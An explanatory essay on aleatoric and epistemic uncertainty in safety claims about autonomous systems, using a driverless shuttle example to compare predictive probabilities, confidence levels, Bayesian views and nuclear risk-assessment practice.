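# Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in safety claims about autonomous systems: stating a probability and the confidence in it

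## The two kinds of uncertainty in a safety claim

A safety claim about an autonomous system usually gives the probability of a bad event. For example, engineers might claim that a driverless shuttle bus fails dangerously on at most one trip in 1,000. They derive this figure from test trips, from a world model (a mathematical description of how the shuttle's actions affect its surroundings), or from both. Two kinds of uncertainty remain. Even if the figure is exactly right, nobody can tell whether the shuttle will fail dangerously on a particular trip. The figure may also be wrong, for example because the world model leaves out black ice or because all the test trips took place in a dry summer.

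Aleatoric uncertainty, from the Latin for dice, is uncertainty about how a chance process will turn out, and it remains even for someone who knows the probabilities. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge and includes doubt about which model or probability is right. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes the first as uncertainty in the world and the second as uncertainty in our beliefs about it.

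*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) illustrates the two kinds of uncertainty with coin tosses. If someone tosses a fair coin 100 times, the number of heads is subject to aleatoric uncertainty. If someone hands you a coin to toss, there is also epistemic uncertainty, because you do not know whether the coin is fair. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares guessing whether a coin will land heads or tails with guessing whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A reader who knows no Swahili might give each answer 50% in both cases. A dictionary would remove the uncertainty about the word, which means head, but not the uncertainty about the toss.

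These examples mix two tests. Writers sometimes sort uncertainties by their source, randomness or ignorance, and sometimes by whether more information could reduce them; *Machine Learning* (2025) finds both tests within a single text. The two tests can give different answers. Whether a child runs into the road on a given trip is plain chance in a model that contains only the time of day. If the school timetable is added, part of that chance turns out to be something the engineers could have known. Gansch and Adee (2023), in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, accordingly call aleatoric uncertainty irreducible only "for a given choice of a probabilistic model". It is disputed whether a distinction that depends on the model is real, but a safety calculation has already fixed its model, which makes the distinction clear enough to work with.

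Gansch and Adee, engineers at the car supplier Bosch, add a third category, "ontological" uncertainty, for things missing from the model that nobody knows are missing. Their example is an astronomer who has only ever seen two planets and whose predictions fail one day because there is a third. More observation steadily improves the estimate of where the two known planets will be, but it doesn't bring the astronomer steadily closer to finding the third. Earlier writers called both kinds of ignorance "epistemic", and that broader usage is more convenient for a safety claim because either kind can make the stated probability wrong.

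The figure itself is a failure probability: the chance of a dangerous failure per trip, under stated conditions of use. Other industries count per hour, per mile or per demand, a demand being an occasion on which, for example, a reactor's protection system has to act. It is not obvious that software has a failure probability at all. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, recall that thirty years earlier some software experts denied it. A program that fails in certain circumstances will always fail when exactly those circumstances recur, the experts said, so where is the randomness? The answer that prevailed is that nobody knows beforehand which circumstances cause failure, or when they will arise in use. (The first half of that answer sounds more like ignorance than chance, though Bloomfield and colleagues file all of it under uncertainty in the world.)

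A claim about dangerous failures per trip has to count both dangerous behaviour caused by a fault and dangerous behaviour when every part works as designed, since both can injure a pedestrian. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers, among other things, driverless vehicles that carry passengers within a predefined area. It defines a failure as a component or system no longer behaving as intended because of a fault. A shuttle that overlooks a pedestrian in fog while every part works as designed has not failed in that sense, and the regulation covers that case separately, under "operational safety".

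Assumption doubt, one part of epistemic uncertainty, is the chance that something the safety calculation takes for granted is false. Bishop and colleagues give the example of a system that handles 4,602 test demands without failure. The testers can then claim, with 99% confidence, that its failure probability is below 1 in 1,000, provided that the tests represent real use and the testers' checks catch every failure. More failure-free demands would raise that confidence but would not show that the tests represent real use. Doubt about that assumption is harder to quantify, and Bishop and colleagues expect that doing so will take expert judgment. In workshop slides, Strigini (2023) calls epistemic uncertainty the elephant in the room because a carefully verified demonstration of safety is sometimes wrong.

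Even specialists use these labels inconsistently. Bishop and colleagues call the doubt that remains after a short test epistemic. Bloomfield and Rushby call it aleatoric and keep "epistemic" for doubts about how the testers ran the test, although Bloomfield is an author of both papers. The older usage, that of Bishop and colleagues, fits the definitions better because a longer test reduces the doubt.

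### Four meanings of "confidence"

People mostly discuss this doubt in terms of "confidence", but the word has at least four meanings in this field. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025), on the safety of automated driving, adopts Burton and Herd's term "assurance uncertainty", meaning uncertainty about the confidence that a claim has been or will be satisfied. That definition is hard to use without first settling what "confidence" means.

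Confidence can be a degree of belief, from 0 to 1, that a stated claim is true, as in "The assessor is 90% sure that the shuttle fails dangerously on at most one trip in 1,000." Another careful assessor may hold a different degree of belief. The claim also contains a probability, that of a dangerous failure on a trip, which is easy to confuse with the assessor's confidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) separates the two with the example of a weather forecaster who announces a sunny day. If one such forecast in 20 has turned out wrong, and the record is a fair guide to the future, the forecaster can add "and I am 95% confident in the forecast". The 95% describes how reliable the forecasting is, and the forecaster could give such a figure even if the forecast were itself a percentage.

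A statistical confidence level is different, because it belongs to a procedure. It is how often, over repeated samples, the procedure gives an interval or bound that contains the true value, if its assumptions hold. For the shuttle: "After 4,602 test trips without a dangerous failure, the operator states at the 99% confidence level that the shuttle fails on fewer than one trip in 1,000." The 99% comes from a short calculation. A shuttle that fails on exactly one trip in 1,000 gets through 4,602 trips cleanly with probability

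0.999^4602 ≈ 0.01,

and a worse shuttle has a smaller chance still. An operator who always applied this rule would therefore clear a shuttle that bad about once in 100 tries at most. Nothing in the arithmetic is a probability that *this* shuttle is a good one. Bishop and colleagues nevertheless restate their result as a 0.01 probability that the failure probability is above 1 in 1,000, which is a degree of belief, and to get there one needs some belief to start from. As it happens, a person who began by treating every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely would also end up at 99%. That coincidence probably helps people slide from one meaning to the other without noticing.

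Confidence can also be stated as a verbal grade, as in "The assessor's confidence that the shuttle meets its target is high." Bloomfield and Rushby use low, medium and high, and mostly advise against numbers for judging the weight of a piece of evidence. Bishop and colleagues mention a British defence standard whose 2007 issue gives guidance in words on how to interpret the same three grades. A reader can't tell from the word "high" alone whether anyone has worked out the degree of belief behind it.

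Finally, engineers also use "confidence" for the score a neural network attaches to each of its outputs, as in "The shuttle's camera network labels the shape ahead a plastic bag, with 95% confidence." This score applies to one image at one moment, and it can be badly off. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two photographs that EfficientNet, an image classifier, misclassified, one as "typewriter keyboard" with a score of 83.14% and the other as "stone wall" with a score of 87.63%. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) warns that a wrong answer with a 95% score may go unquestioned, whereas a visibly unsure one gives a person the chance to step in. Even high scores on every frame of a trip would not give a failure probability for the trip, or a reason to believe one.

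### Two designs with the same number

Suppose a town is choosing between two shuttles. Design A has a long history, and its engineers know that it fails dangerously on one trip in 1,000. Design B is new. There is a 90% chance that it fails dangerously on only one trip in a million, and a 10% chance that its engineers have misunderstood something important and it fails on one trip in 100. The 90% and the 10% are degrees of belief.

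What is the chance that the next trip ends in a dangerous failure? For A it is 0.001. For B, one multiplies each possible failure probability by the chance that it is the true one, and adds:

0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0010009,

or about 1 in 999. This is the predictive probability, the single probability of the next event after averaging over all the models or rates thought possible. With a whole range of possible rates in place of two, the sum becomes an integral, ∫ p f(p) dp, where f(p) describes how strongly the assessor believes in each failure probability p. Bishop and colleagues note that an expert might plug this number into the safety calculation for a larger system, since it takes account of both kinds of uncertainty at once.

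| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Possible failure probabilities per trip | 0.001 | 0.000001 (90% chance) or 0.01 (10% chance) |
| Predictive probability for the next trip | 0.001 | 0.0010009 |
| Degree of belief in "at most 1 in 1,000" | 100% | 90% |
| Degree of belief in "at most 1 in a million" | 0% | 90% |

A passenger taking a single ride has practically no reason to prefer either design. But A's true failure rate is one in 1,000 trips, while B's is either a thousand times lower or ten times higher than that, and the unlikely bad case accounts for more than 99.9% of B's predictive probability of failure. Hüllermeier and Waegeman borrow a similar contrast from Kull and Flach, whose weather forecaster may be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or may give a best estimate of 20% but be very unsure of it for lack of data. A town that plans to run the shuttles for years faces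 different prospects with A and with B.

The table also shows that a confidence figure means little without the claim it goes with. The makers of B can say "at most one trip in a million" with 90% confidence, or "at most one trip in 100" with complete confidence, and both statements describe the same state of knowledge. Barrett and colleagues point out that developers can generally choose between making a strong claim with lower confidence and a weaker claim with higher confidence.

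The lopsided beliefs in design B are realistic, although real beliefs about a new vehicle don't divide neatly into two possibilities. Bloomfield and colleagues asked 12 experts to judge the failure probability of a safety function in a nuclear case study. Three were doubters who gave the system a very high failure rate. The others were about 90% confident that it failed on at most one demand in 100, yet averaging over their beliefs gave a failure probability of 0.01, right on the limit. Their modest doubt about a very bad outcome had used up the whole margin, much as it does in design B. The experiment was small, with 12 people and one system, and Bloomfield and colleagues use it only to show that the lopsided shape is plausible.

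### The safety case, and what to put beside the number

Regulators normally receive figures like these in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. Bloomfield and colleagues quote a definition that requires "a convincing and valid argument". BSI's *safety case* (2023), from the British standards body, defines the term for automated vehicles as an argument "intended to justify" that the system is acceptably safe. This wording seems more realistic, since some safety cases turn out to be wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby trace the idea to the 1970s, when safety engineers began to require an explanation of how a system's design, checks and tests combine to make it safe. In the 1990s, the argument came to be structured as a tree, with the main claim at the top, the smaller claims that support it below,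 and the evidence at the ends of the branches. A shuttle's tree might rest the "one trip in 1,000" on the claims that the checks on the test trips were sound, that the test procedure was sound, and that the software in the tests is the software now in service. Doubt about any of these claims is assumption doubt about the figure.

Safety cases matter more for driverless vehicles than they did a few years ago. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the regulation as building on a safety-case approach, in which manufacturers have to demonstrate that their systems pose no unreasonable risk. In a GlobalAutoRegs record of the forum's March session, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explains that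 the drafts rely more on the safety case, safety management and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, so a good deal depends on how well officials can judge a safety argument.

Top-level claims in safety cases are often flat statements, such as "deploying the system does not pose unacceptable risk", and Barrett and colleagues observe that this leaves the reader asking how much confidence to have in them. Adding a probability to the claim does not answer that question. For a long time, the standards did not address it either. Bishop and colleagues found in 2011 that IEC 61508, the general international standard for the safety of computer-based systems, ties its safety levels to ranges of failure probability but does not specify how confident anyone should be that a system falls in its range. If a rule required only the probability of failure on the next trip, the numbers for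 designs A and B would be practically the same.

People disagree about what a safety claim should give besides the predictive probability. Some say nothing more is needed, because that probability already includes the doubt. Others want a degree of belief that the failure probability is below a stated limit. Those who distrust beliefs prefer a statistical bound from test data, with its confidence level. Conservative Bayesian inference calculates the worst risk compatible with the few beliefs an assessor is willing to state. Some safety engineers would emphasize the reasons for trusting the claim and the remaining doubts about it, and add at most a verbal grade.

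## The case for reporting a single probability

Bayesian statisticians would report design B's predictive probability, about 1 in 999, and many would report nothing else. They treat every probability as a measure of what somebody knows, so they think the 1 in 999 already includes the engineers' 10% doubt about whether they have understood the shuttle, and that asking how confident the engineers are in that figure is asking about the same doubt again.

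Lindley (2000), in *The Philosophy of Statistics*, explains how a number can measure knowledge by comparing an uncertain event with drawing a ball from an urn. If an assessor considers a dangerous failure on the next trip exactly as uncertain as drawing the only red ball from an urn of 999, the assessor's probability of that failure is 1/999. This probability covers everything that bears on the trip, from worn brakes to a mistake in the world model. Lindley also argues that such numbers must obey the rules of probability. One reason is that a bookmaker whose odds break those rules can face a set of bets on which he loses whatever happens.

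Still, most people feel surer of some probabilities than of others. Savage (1972) acknowledges this feeling in *Foundations of Statistics*, which was first published in 1954 and founded much of this school. He considers expressing it through second-order probabilities, meaning probabilities that a probability has a particular value, but rejects them. One of his objections, which he credits to Max Woodbury, is that anyone could average over the second-order probabilities to get an ordinary probability of the event, so nothing would be gained. Also, if an assessor needs a second probability to express doubt about the first, a third seems necessary to express doubt about the second, and so on without end.

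### How the two levels collapse into one

Woodbury's averaging takes two steps. Suppose an assessor does not know the shuttle's failure probability p and describes their beliefs about it with the density f(p). The rules of probability let the assessor split the next failure into the ways it could come about, one for each possible p:

P(failure on the next trip) = ∫ P(failure | p) f(p) dp.

If the assessor knew p, their probability of a failure on the next trip would simply be p. So P(failure | p) = p, and

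P(failure on the next trip) = ∫ p f(p) dp,

which is the mean of the assessor's beliefs about p.

The second step needs care. Kyburg's *Higher Order Probabilities* (2013, written in the 1980s) discusses it using a loaded die. The long-run frequency of twos is a good guide to the tenth toss if that toss is ordinary, but not if the person throwing can control the outcome. Likewise, an assessor who knows that tonight's trip will run in fog should not use a p that describes trips in all weather.

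Now suppose the town has to decide whether to run one trip. A safe trip is worth g to the town and a dangerous failure costs it L. For a known p, the expected value of the trip is

(1 − p)g − pL = g − (g + L)p.

This is a straight line in p, so its average depends only on the average of p. If f(p) has mean m, the trip is worth g − (g + L)m, however widely the assessor's beliefs spread around m. A town that maximises expected value therefore needs only m, which is 0.001 for design A and 0.0010009 for design B. Kyburg derives the same result for any finite set of options and outcomes.

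By Kyburg's account, the philosopher Brian Skyrms disagreed and thought second-order probabilities essential to a correct description of belief, partly because they help to explain how beliefs change with new evidence. The disagreement matters little for a single trip, since Skyrms too accepted that the first-order probability must equal the average of the second-order ones.

### Where the feeling of confidence comes from

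People hesitate much more over some probabilities than others, which seems odd if a single number is enough. The probabilist Bruno de Finetti offered an explanation in a 1977 paper on whether probabilities of probabilities are a real problem or a misunderstanding. *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* (Pearl, 2013), a paper from the 1980s, develops this explanation, which is that being unsure of a probability means knowing of other events that may well happen and would change it.

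In de Finetti's example, somebody hesitates to give a probability that the home team will win a football match, because the star player may be suspended, the field may be wet and the players may get a bonus. In Pearl's numerical version, the chance of a win ranges from 40% to 70%, depending on how these three matters turn out. Weighting each combination by its probability gives 53%, with a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. If the person then learns that the star will play and that the field will probably be wet, the probability rises to 56% and the standard deviation falls to about 6 points. The probability and the standard deviation come from one ordinary model, and Pearl concludes that nobody needs a separate notation for confidence. *The Random Conditional Distribution for Higher-Order Probabilistic Inference* (2019), on software for such calculations, likewise derives higher-order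 probabilities entirely from the original model.

The spread, however, depends on which events the modeller lists, which is a good reason to report a single number. De Finetti warned that a clever enough list could produce any spread without changing the probability. An engineer who adds the school timetable to a model of children running into the road will get a wider spread from trip to trip, but the average over all trips need not change. Pearl tries to limit this freedom by counting only causes of the event and of the observations at hand, but he still finds that people's sense of confidence varies with the assumptions they spell out.

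Lindley adds another argument. Nobody observes a failure probability, but we can observe whether a trip ends in a dangerous failure. We can therefore score a person's predictions of trips, for example by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a failure, 0 for none). Weather forecasters have trained with scores like this. For failures as rare as one in 1,000 trips, though, it would take thousands of trips to tell a good predictor from a mediocre one.

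These arguments work best when the assessor is also the person who decides. Flage, Aven and colleagues, in *Concerns, challenges and directions of development for the issue of representing uncertainty*, object that risk analysts usually hand their results to politicians or officials. Two analysts can arrive at the same probability, one from abundant data and reliable models, the other from strong assumptions and very little data. An official who sees only the probability can't tell these cases apart. Lindley, rejecting a proposal to replace each probability with an upper and a lower one, writes that probability "contains a measure of its own precision". That is true of the whole density f(p), but not of its mean, which doesn't show the difference between designs A and B.

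### Ellsberg's urns

In 1961 the decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg challenged the idea that only the mean should matter, even to the person deciding. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Another holds 100 balls, all red or black, in an unknown proportion. You win a prize if you draw the colour you bet on. Many people would rather draw from the first urn, whether they are betting on red or on black. No single set of probabilities fits those choices, because they imply that red and black each have a probability below 1/2 in the second urn, although the two must add up to 1. Economists call this preference ambiguity aversion.

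The preference for the first urn looks like a mistake if you can choose your colour by tossing a fair coin. Your chance of winning with the second urn is then exactly 1/2 whatever it contains, the same as with the first. Zappia (2021), in *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox, and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities*, recounts how the statistician Howard Raiffa defended Savage with a similar argument. Raiffa's experimental subjects tended to revise their choices to fit Savage's axioms after he suggested another way of looking at the problem, and he concluded that people need teaching about uncertainty. Ellsberg replied that Raiffa's version left out significant information. Many of Ellsberg's own subjects had kept their choices after thinking them over.

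According to Ellsberg, one of them was Savage, whom he tested in February 1958. Zappia searched Savage's letters and found no denial of this, even in private correspondence with de Finetti. Savage had earlier broken his own axioms on a puzzle set by the French economist Maurice Allais, but he changed that choice on reflection and called it an error. He was more open-minded about Ellsberg's urns, and his letters suggest he would have considered revised axioms if his critics had been able to work them out in full.

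Economists later supplied some. In the smooth ambiguity model, which Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji published in 2005, a person works out the expected utility U(p) of an option for each possible p, and then, before averaging, passes it through a further function φ:

value = ∫ φ(U(p)) f(p) dp.

If φ is a straight line, only the mean of U(p) matters, as before. If φ bends downwards, bad possibilities weigh more heavily and the spread counts against the option. As an arbitrary illustration, suppose a town penalises each possible failure probability by its square. Design A gets a penalty of 0.001² = 0.000001. Design B gets

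0.9 × 0.000001² + 0.1 × 0.01² ≈ 0.00001,

which is ten times as much. The town would treat B like a shuttle known to fail on about one trip in 316.

For one ride, that seems hard to defend. A town that paid extra for A would feel less uneasy but should expect just as many injuries. Some apparent ambiguity aversion is reasonable, though. If a stranger lets someone bet only on red, that person can't choose the colour by tossing a coin, and may reasonably wonder whether the urn was rigged against red. A town that hears about design B from its manufacturer has similar grounds for suspicion. It should include that suspicion in f(p) by giving the bad possibility more than 10%, which raises the mean. Using a curved φ instead would make a judgment about the manufacturer look like an attitude to uncertainty.

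Showing two levels of uncertainty in a risk analysis does not commit anyone to ambiguity aversion. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, in *Risk Analysis and Decision Theory*, match three formats that the risk analysts Kaplan and Garrick described in 1981 with three theories of choice:

| Format of the risk analysis | Matching theory of choice |
|---|---|
| "Frequency": known chances of each outcome | Von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected utility |
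| "Probability": degrees of belief in each outcome | Savage's subjective expected utility |
| "Probability of frequency": degrees of belief about unknown chances | "Classical subjective expected utility", from 2013 |

The theory in the last row separates the chances from the beliefs about them, but it assumes that the decision maker satisfies Savage's axioms and one consistency condition. The decisions are therefore the same as those based on the averaged probabilities. The analyst can show both levels, but the spread of beliefs about the chances changes the choice only if the decision maker also adopts something like a nonlinear φ.

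### Mean values in nuclear regulation

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long made decisions in roughly this way. Its 1998 Regulatory Guide 1.174 covers changes that operators want to make to a licensed plant. The operator calculates how much a change would raise the yearly frequency of damage to the reactor core, and compares the mean value with numerical guidelines. An increase of less than one in a million per reactor-year counts as very small, and an increase of more than one in 100,000 is normally not allowed. For increases in between, the operator also has to show that the plant's total core damage frequency is below one in 10,000 per reactor-year. The operator calculates the mean from a distribution that reflects uncertainty about component failure rates and any model uncertainty that the analysis represents.

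The practice is consistent with the views of George Apostolakis, a risk analyst who later served on the Commission. In a passage that Flage and colleagues quote, he wrote that there is "only one kind of uncertainty", which comes from lack of knowledge, and that distinctions between probabilities are made only for convenience.

Using the mean also makes it harder to overlook an unlikely disaster. A regulator who asked for design B's median or "most likely" failure probability would be told "one in a million" and miss almost all of the risk. But the mean only includes possibilities that somebody put into the analysis, and under the guide, a decision can't rest on the mean alone. Operators must also examine the assumptions that most affect the result, and show that the plant keeps adequate safety margins and several independent layers of protection.

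The guide also warns about components that share an unknown failure rate. Suppose a vehicle has two identical braking systems, and each fails on a given trip with the probabilities of design B. If the engineers have misunderstood one system, they have misunderstood both. Even if the failures are otherwise independent, the chance that both systems fail is

0.9 × 0.000001² + 0.1 × 0.01² ≈ 0.00001,

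or one in 100,000. An engineer who simply squared the mean would get about one in a million, which is ten times too low. So the mean is the right number to report at the end of a calculation, but it can be the wrong one to put in at the beginning.

### Keeping the rest of the distribution

A town that plans 1,000 trips should expect about one dangerous failure with either design. The chance of at least one is about 63% with A and only about 10% with B, but if B does fail, it will probably fail around ten times. If the town could not change course and every failure were equally bad, it would still need only the mean. But most towns would withdraw a shuttle after a dangerous failure. Under that rule, the expected number of failures is 0.63 for A and 0.10 for B. B is then much the better choice, even though the engineers understand it less well and the ambiguity-averse town with the squared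 penalty would have chosen A.

B is the better choice because the town can learn about it. One dangerous failure would raise B's predictive probability from 1 in 999 to about 1 in 100, and 1,000 clean trips would lower it to about one in a million. Neither result would change A's probability. Savage shows more generally that if the order of the trials doesn't matter to a person, past trials are irrelevant to their predictions only if they were certain of the rate from the start.

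Learning also requires allowing for unexpected failure rates. The engineers of design B have considered only two failure probabilities. If the shuttle failed on every tenth trip, they would keep predicting one failure in 100, because no evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero. The remedy is to give no possibility a probability of zero unless logic excludes it. Lindley (1980), in *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, calls this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's advice to the Church of Scotland to remember that it might be wrong. Lindley accepts that people will use simpler models in practice, provided they are prepared to abandon them when the data look strange.

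Bayesians answer the critics by keeping the whole distribution for learning and planning, and reporting its mean for the decision at hand. Lindley calls the whole distribution a complete description of what a person currently understands about an unknown quantity. He also says a statistician should sometimes pass it on, for example when a doctor needs the distribution of a drug's efficacy to work out a particular patient's prospects. An official who licenses a fleet is more often in the doctor's position than the passenger's, because the licence covers many trips and the official can usually withdraw it.

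## The case for reporting a probability and the confidence in it

Many engineers would give the licensing official two numbers for each shuttle: a limit on how often it fails dangerously, and their degree of belief that the true rate is below that limit. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, worked out a general form of this report. They thought people had argued for 200 years about the meaning of probability largely because one word stood for two useful ideas, so they gave each idea its own name. A frequency is the outcome of repeated trials, such as the share of a million shuttle trips that would end in a dangerous failure. That share is a fact about the shuttle even if nobody runs the million trips. A probability measures somebody's state of knowledge. People can be uncertain about a frequency, so it makes sense to give probabilities for its possible values.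 Kaplan and Garrick call the result "probability of frequency".

A coin illustrates the difference between a probability and the confidence in it. The probability of heads on the next toss is a single number. A prediction of the percentage of heads in the next 10,000 tosses is a curve showing how strongly you believe in each percentage. The mean of the curve is the probability of heads on the next toss, but different curves can have the same mean. Suppose one coin is fair and another has either two heads or two tails, with equal chances. The next toss of each has a 50% chance of heads. In 10,000 tosses, the fair coin will land heads about half the time, while the other will land heads every time or never.

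For a whole system, the analysts list what can go wrong, how often, and how bad the damage would be. They can then plot how often damage of a given size or worse occurs. On the shuttle's plot, one point might show how often a trip injures at least one person, and another how often a trip injures at least ten. Since nobody knows the true curve, Kaplan and Garrick draw a family of curves, each labelled with a degree of belief. For any level of damage, the analysts are 90% confident that damage at least that bad occurs no more often than the curve labelled 0.90 shows. Averaging over the family gives the ordinary probability, so a reader who wants only the mean can still get it.

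Reading a single curve from the family can mislead, though. At 90% confidence, the limit for design B is one dangerous failure in a million trips, a thousand times lower than A's, but at 95% confidence it is one in 100, ten times higher than A's. If a regulation fixed one confidence level in advance, that choice would unintentionally determine which design looked safer. Kaplan and Garrick compare designs by putting the two families of curves side by side.

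### The Reactor Safety Study

Kaplan and Garrick observe that whenever analysts present a risk curve, somebody asks how confident they are in it. Their example is the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975 and which estimated the probability and consequences of accidents at American nuclear power plants. The Commission later asked seven experts to review it. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the study's probability of a core melt was too high or too low, but they were certain that its error bounds, a factor of five, were too narrow. They said that they could not supply a better number in the time they had.

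One of the study's calculations shows how it lost track of its own doubt. The analysts wanted the probability that three neighbouring control rods in a reactor would all fail. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 times. If the rods fail independently, the chance that all three fail is

0.0001³ = 10⁻¹².

If one rod failure in 100 takes the other rods with it, the chance is

0.01 × 0.0001 = 10⁻⁶.

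These two answers differ by a factor of a million. The analysts multiplied them, took the square root and reported 10⁻⁹. An ordinary average would have been 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind", and they preferred to give only bounds when knowledge was so poor. The analysts did not know whether the rods fail together, and readers could not have learned of this uncertainty from the reported figure.

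The study also reported medians, which some readers mistook for means, so they thought it predicted fewer failures than it did. Its executive summary, by far the most widely read part, put too little emphasis on the uncertainty.

The nuclear industry disputed some of this. *WASH-1400* (1981), a comparison of the study's predictions with operating experience, cites an industry report that concluded the error bounds were perhaps too narrow, but not necessarily "greatly" so. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* concluded that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high and its error bars 13 times too small. If that is right, the study overestimated the risk from reactors and understated the uncertainty in its estimate. If it had reported only a single probability, critics could have disputed only the risk estimate.

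### Scenarios nobody has thought of

Some critics of the study objected that the list of possible accidents is infinite, so any analysis must leave some out, and they worried about the omitted ones. Kaplan and Garrick respond by adding a category called "other" for every scenario the analysts have not thought of, and estimating its frequency like that of any other category. The analysts always have at least one piece of evidence, which is that no such accident has happened yet, since otherwise it would be on the list. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence, determines how much weight that evidence gets.

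They also point out that every alternative to a nuclear reactor has an "other" category too. The same is true of a bus with a human driver, so unknown scenarios alone are no reason to reject the shuttle. But human-driven buses have been in use for decades, so their "other" category should be much smaller than the shuttle's.

The 10% chance that the engineers of design B have misunderstood something important is a kind of "other" category. The estimated chance of failure depends heavily on the starting assumptions. After 1,000 trips without a failure, B's engineers would put the chance of failure on the next trip at about one in a million, while someone who started by treating every failure probability as equally likely would put it at one in 1,002. Kaplan and Garrick argue that two rational people with the same total information must reach the same probability, but they count general background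 knowledge as part of that information, and people seldom agree about what their background knowledge implies.

The seven reviewers of the Reactor Safety Study also disagreed, although they had the same evidence, several hundred reactor-years in which no commercial reactor core had melted. Some concluded that unidentified accident sequences could raise the estimated risk by a small factor at most. Others had what Lewis and colleagues call "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up". Frank von Hippel, one of the reviewers, doubted that anyone could apply the method to a system as complex as a nuclear plant and be highly confident that a core melt was much rarer than experience alone could show. An "other" category helps by giving such people a number to disagree about, but it doesn't settle the disagreement.

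### A thousand trips

Designs A and B are practically the same for a single trip, but not for 1,000. The chance that A completes 1,000 trips without a dangerous failure is

0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37.

For B, one works out the chance separately for each possible failure probability and then averages:

0.9 × 0.999999^1000 + 0.1 × 0.99^1000 ≈ 0.90.

Nearly all of this comes from the first term, because the shuttle has almost no chance of 1,000 clean trips if the engineers have misunderstood it.

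| Over 1,000 trips | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of dangerous failures | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Chance of none | 37% | 90% |
| Chance of five or more | 0.4% | 9.7% |
| Standard deviation of the number of failures | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Predictive probability for the next trip, after 1,000 clean ones | 0.001 | 0.00000105 |

The standard deviations are useful because they let us separate the two kinds of uncertainty. If N is the number of failures in n trips and p is the unknown failure probability, then

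Var(N) = E[np(1 − p)] + Var(np).

The first term is the aleatoric part, the scatter that would remain if we knew p. The second is the epistemic part, which comes from not knowing p. Over 1,000 trips, A's variance is about 1, all of it aleatoric. B has an aleatoric part of about 1 and an epistemic part of about 9.

The aleatoric part of the variance grows in proportion to n, but the epistemic part grows with n². Over 10,000 trips, the expected number of failures is about ten for either design. A's standard deviation is about 3, so the town can plan for roughly ten failures, but B's is about 30. Running more trips averages out the luck of individual trips, but not a misunderstanding that affects every B shuttle. An insurer that covered ten towns running B would be exposed to the same misunderstanding in all ten.

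The flaw can also affect the whole fleet at once. A town that withdraws B after its first dangerous failure avoids most of the harm if the trips take place one after another. But if 1,000 B shuttles each make their first trip on the same morning, there is a 10% chance of around ten failures before the town can withdraw them. If the town instead sends out 100 shuttles at a time and stops after any batch with a failure, the expected number of failures in ten batches is about 0.16 for B, compared with 0.66 for A. A gradual launch therefore keeps most of the benefit of being able to withdraw a bad design. This matters much more for B than for A, but the predictive probability for the first trip doesn't show the difference because it is nearly identical for both.

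Clean trips also change what the engineers should believe. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that B is the bad version after 1,000 clean trips is

(0.1 × 0.99^1000) / (0.9 × 0.999999^1000 + 0.1 × 0.99^1000) ≈ 0.0000048.

That brings the predictive probability down to the 0.00000105 in the table. Even after a much shorter test of 239 trips without a failure, the engineers' confidence that B fails on at most one trip in a million rises from 90% to 99%.

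Testing does not do this for A, so its engineers would have to change the shuttle to make it safer. The makers of B should test first, because there is a 90% chance that nothing needs changing. A practical reason to report the confidence as well as the probability is that it helps people decide whether to spend money on tests or on a new design.

The calculation for B assumed that a bad shuttle would fail as often in the tests as in service. If the misunderstanding is about black ice and all the test trips take place in summer, the tests leave the 10% unchanged.

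### A most likely value of 0.003 and a mean of 0.01

Real beliefs about a new system are smoother than the engineers' beliefs about B, but Bloomfield and colleagues show that these beliefs can have much the same effect. They consider a safety function that acts on demand, such as an emergency shutdown, which IEC 61508 grades by safety integrity level. A level 2 function fails on between one in 1,000 and one in 100 demands, and a level 1 function fails on between one in 100 and one in 10.

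Suppose an assessor thinks the most likely failure probability is 0.003, comfortably inside level 2. The assessor is unsure of this, and since the true value can't be below zero but could be far above 0.003, the doubt mostly lies on the high side. Bloomfield and colleagues represent such beliefs with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the failure probability follows the familiar bell curve. If σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm, then

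log₁₀(mean / most likely value) ≈ 0.65σ².

The mean therefore moves away from the most likely value as the assessor becomes less sure. With σ at about 0.9, the most likely value is still 0.003 but the mean is 0.01, at the edge of level 1. The assessor is then only about 67% confident that the function belongs in level 2 or better. With σ at 1.2, the mean is nearly ten times the most likely value.

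This makes "best estimate" ambiguous. In the example where the mean is 0.01, three analysts with the same beliefs could honestly report the most likely value (0.003), the median (about 0.0067) or the mean. A second assessor might also give 0.003 as the most likely value but be sure enough of it that the mean is only 0.004. That assessor would be about 99% confident in level 2.

The result depends on the distribution of beliefs being skewed. If it were symmetric, becoming more confident would not change the mean. The choice of a lognormal matters little, since Bloomfield and colleagues got similar results with another skewed distribution.

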